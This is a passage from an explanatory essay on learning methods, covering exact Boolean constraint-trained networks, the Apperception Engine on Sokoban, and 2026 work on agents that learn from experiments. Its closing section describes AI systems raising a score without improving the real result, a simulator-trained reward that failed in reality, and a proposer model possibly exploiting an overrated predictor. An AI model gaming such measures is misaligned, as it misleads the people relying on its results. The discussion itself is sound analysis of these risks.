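Two copies of one output start at 0.9 and −0.2, with β = 0.2, and the only condition on each copy is that it is 1 or −1. Rounding gives 1 and −1, so 2A(z) − z is 1.1 and −1.8. Averaging these to make them agree gives −0.35 for both. The step changes the copies to 0.63 and −0.07, and the next one changes them to 0.37 and 0.07. Both now round to 1, and further steps bring the expression in brackets to zero. The rounding jumps, but this does no harm because the method never uses a slope. The copies still pass through values between −1 and 1 on the way, as the weights and gates do in gradient training, and only the solution is exact.

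The paper reports strong results on problems that have an exact rule. In one test, random five-layer circuits turned 32-bit strings into other 32-bit strings. With 256 or more examples, its method's accuracy on new strings was approaching 100% within a million steps. An information-theoretic estimate suggests that at least 130 to 180 examples are necessary, so 256 is close to the minimum. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent on the same data showed no sign of approaching 100%.

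Another test used data from a cellular automaton called rule 30. In a row of 16 cells, each cell's next value is its left neighbour XOR (itself OR its right neighbour). The constraint method learned this rule from 96 of the 65,536 possible rows. Gradient descent also reached 100% with 96 examples once the loss included a penalty that favours sparse weights. When the data showed only every second step of the automaton, gradient descent struggled even to fit the training examples, while the constraint method did better.

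These comparisons use a standard network whose penalty settings the paper did not tune for each task, so a better gradient method might narrow the gap. The constraint method also had an advantage, because its networks had the same number of layers as the circuits and the same limit on inputs per gate. The paper acknowledges that good generalisation depends heavily on this choice. The claim that only gradient-based training has kept networks from using Boolean values seems too strong, because Petersen and colleagues obtained exact logic gates by gradient descent.

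Exact values inside a network do little to meet the four requirements. The network learns whatever rule produced its labels, true or false. It could have one output for P and another for not-P and return 1 for both. It has no value for "don't know", although engineers could treat a sum that falls inside the margin as "don't know". The paper proposes letting a small share of the training bits be wrong, so that the solution would identify the wrong ones. This might catch random mislabelling, but a consistent false rule would satisfy all the constraints. The current software runs on a single processor core and needs a copy of the network for every example in a batch, and the paper leaves language for later.

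### Searching for a theory of the input

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues introduced in *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), looks for a small logic program that explains a series of observations. A later paper, *Apperception*, gives an example with two sensors, a and b, each of which is on or off. At first both are on, then only a is off, then only b is off, and the pattern repeats, with some readings missing. The engine can explain this by inventing a third sensor, c, which is off at first, and placing the three in a ring where each sensor takes the state its neighbour had a moment earlier. This theory predicts the later readings and fills in the missing ones.

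The engine accepts a theory only if it reproduces every observation and meets several conditions of unity, borrowed from Kant. One is that every property must belong to a constraint such as "each sensor is either on or off, and not both". The search excludes any theory that violates such a constraint, so the engine can't assert this kind of contradiction. It looks for the shortest of the remaining theories. Evans and colleagues report that the engine clearly outperformed neural networks in several domains, and that it did noticeably worse when they removed any one of the conditions.

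The original version needed input already converted to symbols. *Apperception* removes this requirement by adding a small neural network that sorts image patches into types, with weights and outputs that are all 0 or 1. If a patch could show either of two blocks, the engine receives "this is block 2 or block 3" and works out which reading fits. Because the network is a logic program, one solver can find its weights and the rules together.

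The test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. Given 17 noisy images of 20 by 20 pixels and the man's moves, the engine learned rules that are correct for a Sokoban world of any size. A neural network improved with more examples, up to 10,000, but never became fully accurate. Small errors matter in planning because they build up over many steps, as they do in a long proof.

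On Sokoban, the engine meets most of the requirements. The images depend on what happened in the game, and if blocks moved differently, the images would differ and the old rules would no longer explain them. The engine is weakest at withholding judgement. A theory gives a complete description of every moment, including those with no observations, and if two theories are equally short, the solver picks one. For the two sensors, another theory with no hidden sensor explains the same readings and is only slightly longer.

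The engine is extremely computationally demanding. The 17 images took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory, and *Apperception* describes Atari games as harder in every dimension. Careless programming isn't the cause, since *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) notes that the system can build considerably larger programs than the best comparable systems. The translation from images to symbols also relied on people to supply the size of the grid squares and the rule that each object is always in exactly one of them. The engine also assumes that the world follows discrete rules without exceptions, so it would struggle with flowing water or with a cause that only usually has its effect.

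### Learning from what happens

None of these methods supplies facts missing from its data. Researchers have recently tried to get such facts by experiment, using agents, systems that take actions and observe the results. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model attempts a task, receives feedback from the environment, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Training then reinforces the second attempt if it succeeds. The paper reports gains of up to 81% over strong reinforcement-learning methods in complex multi-step environments, and up to 11% in reasoning tasks that use tools.

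*LabEvolver* (2026) applies a similar idea to a laboratory robot that pours measured quantities and adjusts the acidity of solutions. The weights of its language model never change, but its behaviour can, because the system turns feedback from each attempt into guidance for later ones. This feedback is about as direct as a signal can be, since the amount of liquid in a beaker doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

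But a measurement can still differ from what engineers care about. *OPERA* (2026), which tests language models that run optical experiments, classifies a decision as raising the score without improving the physical result if the score rises by more than its normal variation between repeated tests while a separate physical measure does not. Simulators have the same problem on a larger scale. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward for training a robot. Eureka found one reward using only an unvaried simulation, with no safety instruction. The four-legged robot trained with it did not walk in reality, where its forward speed was 0.0 metres per second.

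Real experiments avoid this mismatch but are slow and expensive. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) tries to learn which electrical pulse produces a described behaviour in xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that move by themselves. Each training example requires an experiment, so the paper examines what one can learn from laboratories' existing recordings. It also tests whether a language model's judgement of a xenobot's behaviour agrees with independent measurements before relying on it.

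Research on AI itself has the same difficulty. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on over 2,600 records of experiments that took more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 65 hours each. Giving language models knowledge from these records improved the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses such predictions as the reward for training a model that proposes experiments, because testing each proposal would mean training another model. It also adds some predicted results to the pool of experience as "synthetic outcomes". Most of the signal then comes from one model's predictions, which are tied to the facts only through the original records. The proposing model could learn to suggest experiments that the predictor overrates, just as a prover can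 learn to use a loophole, and only an actual training run would reveal it.
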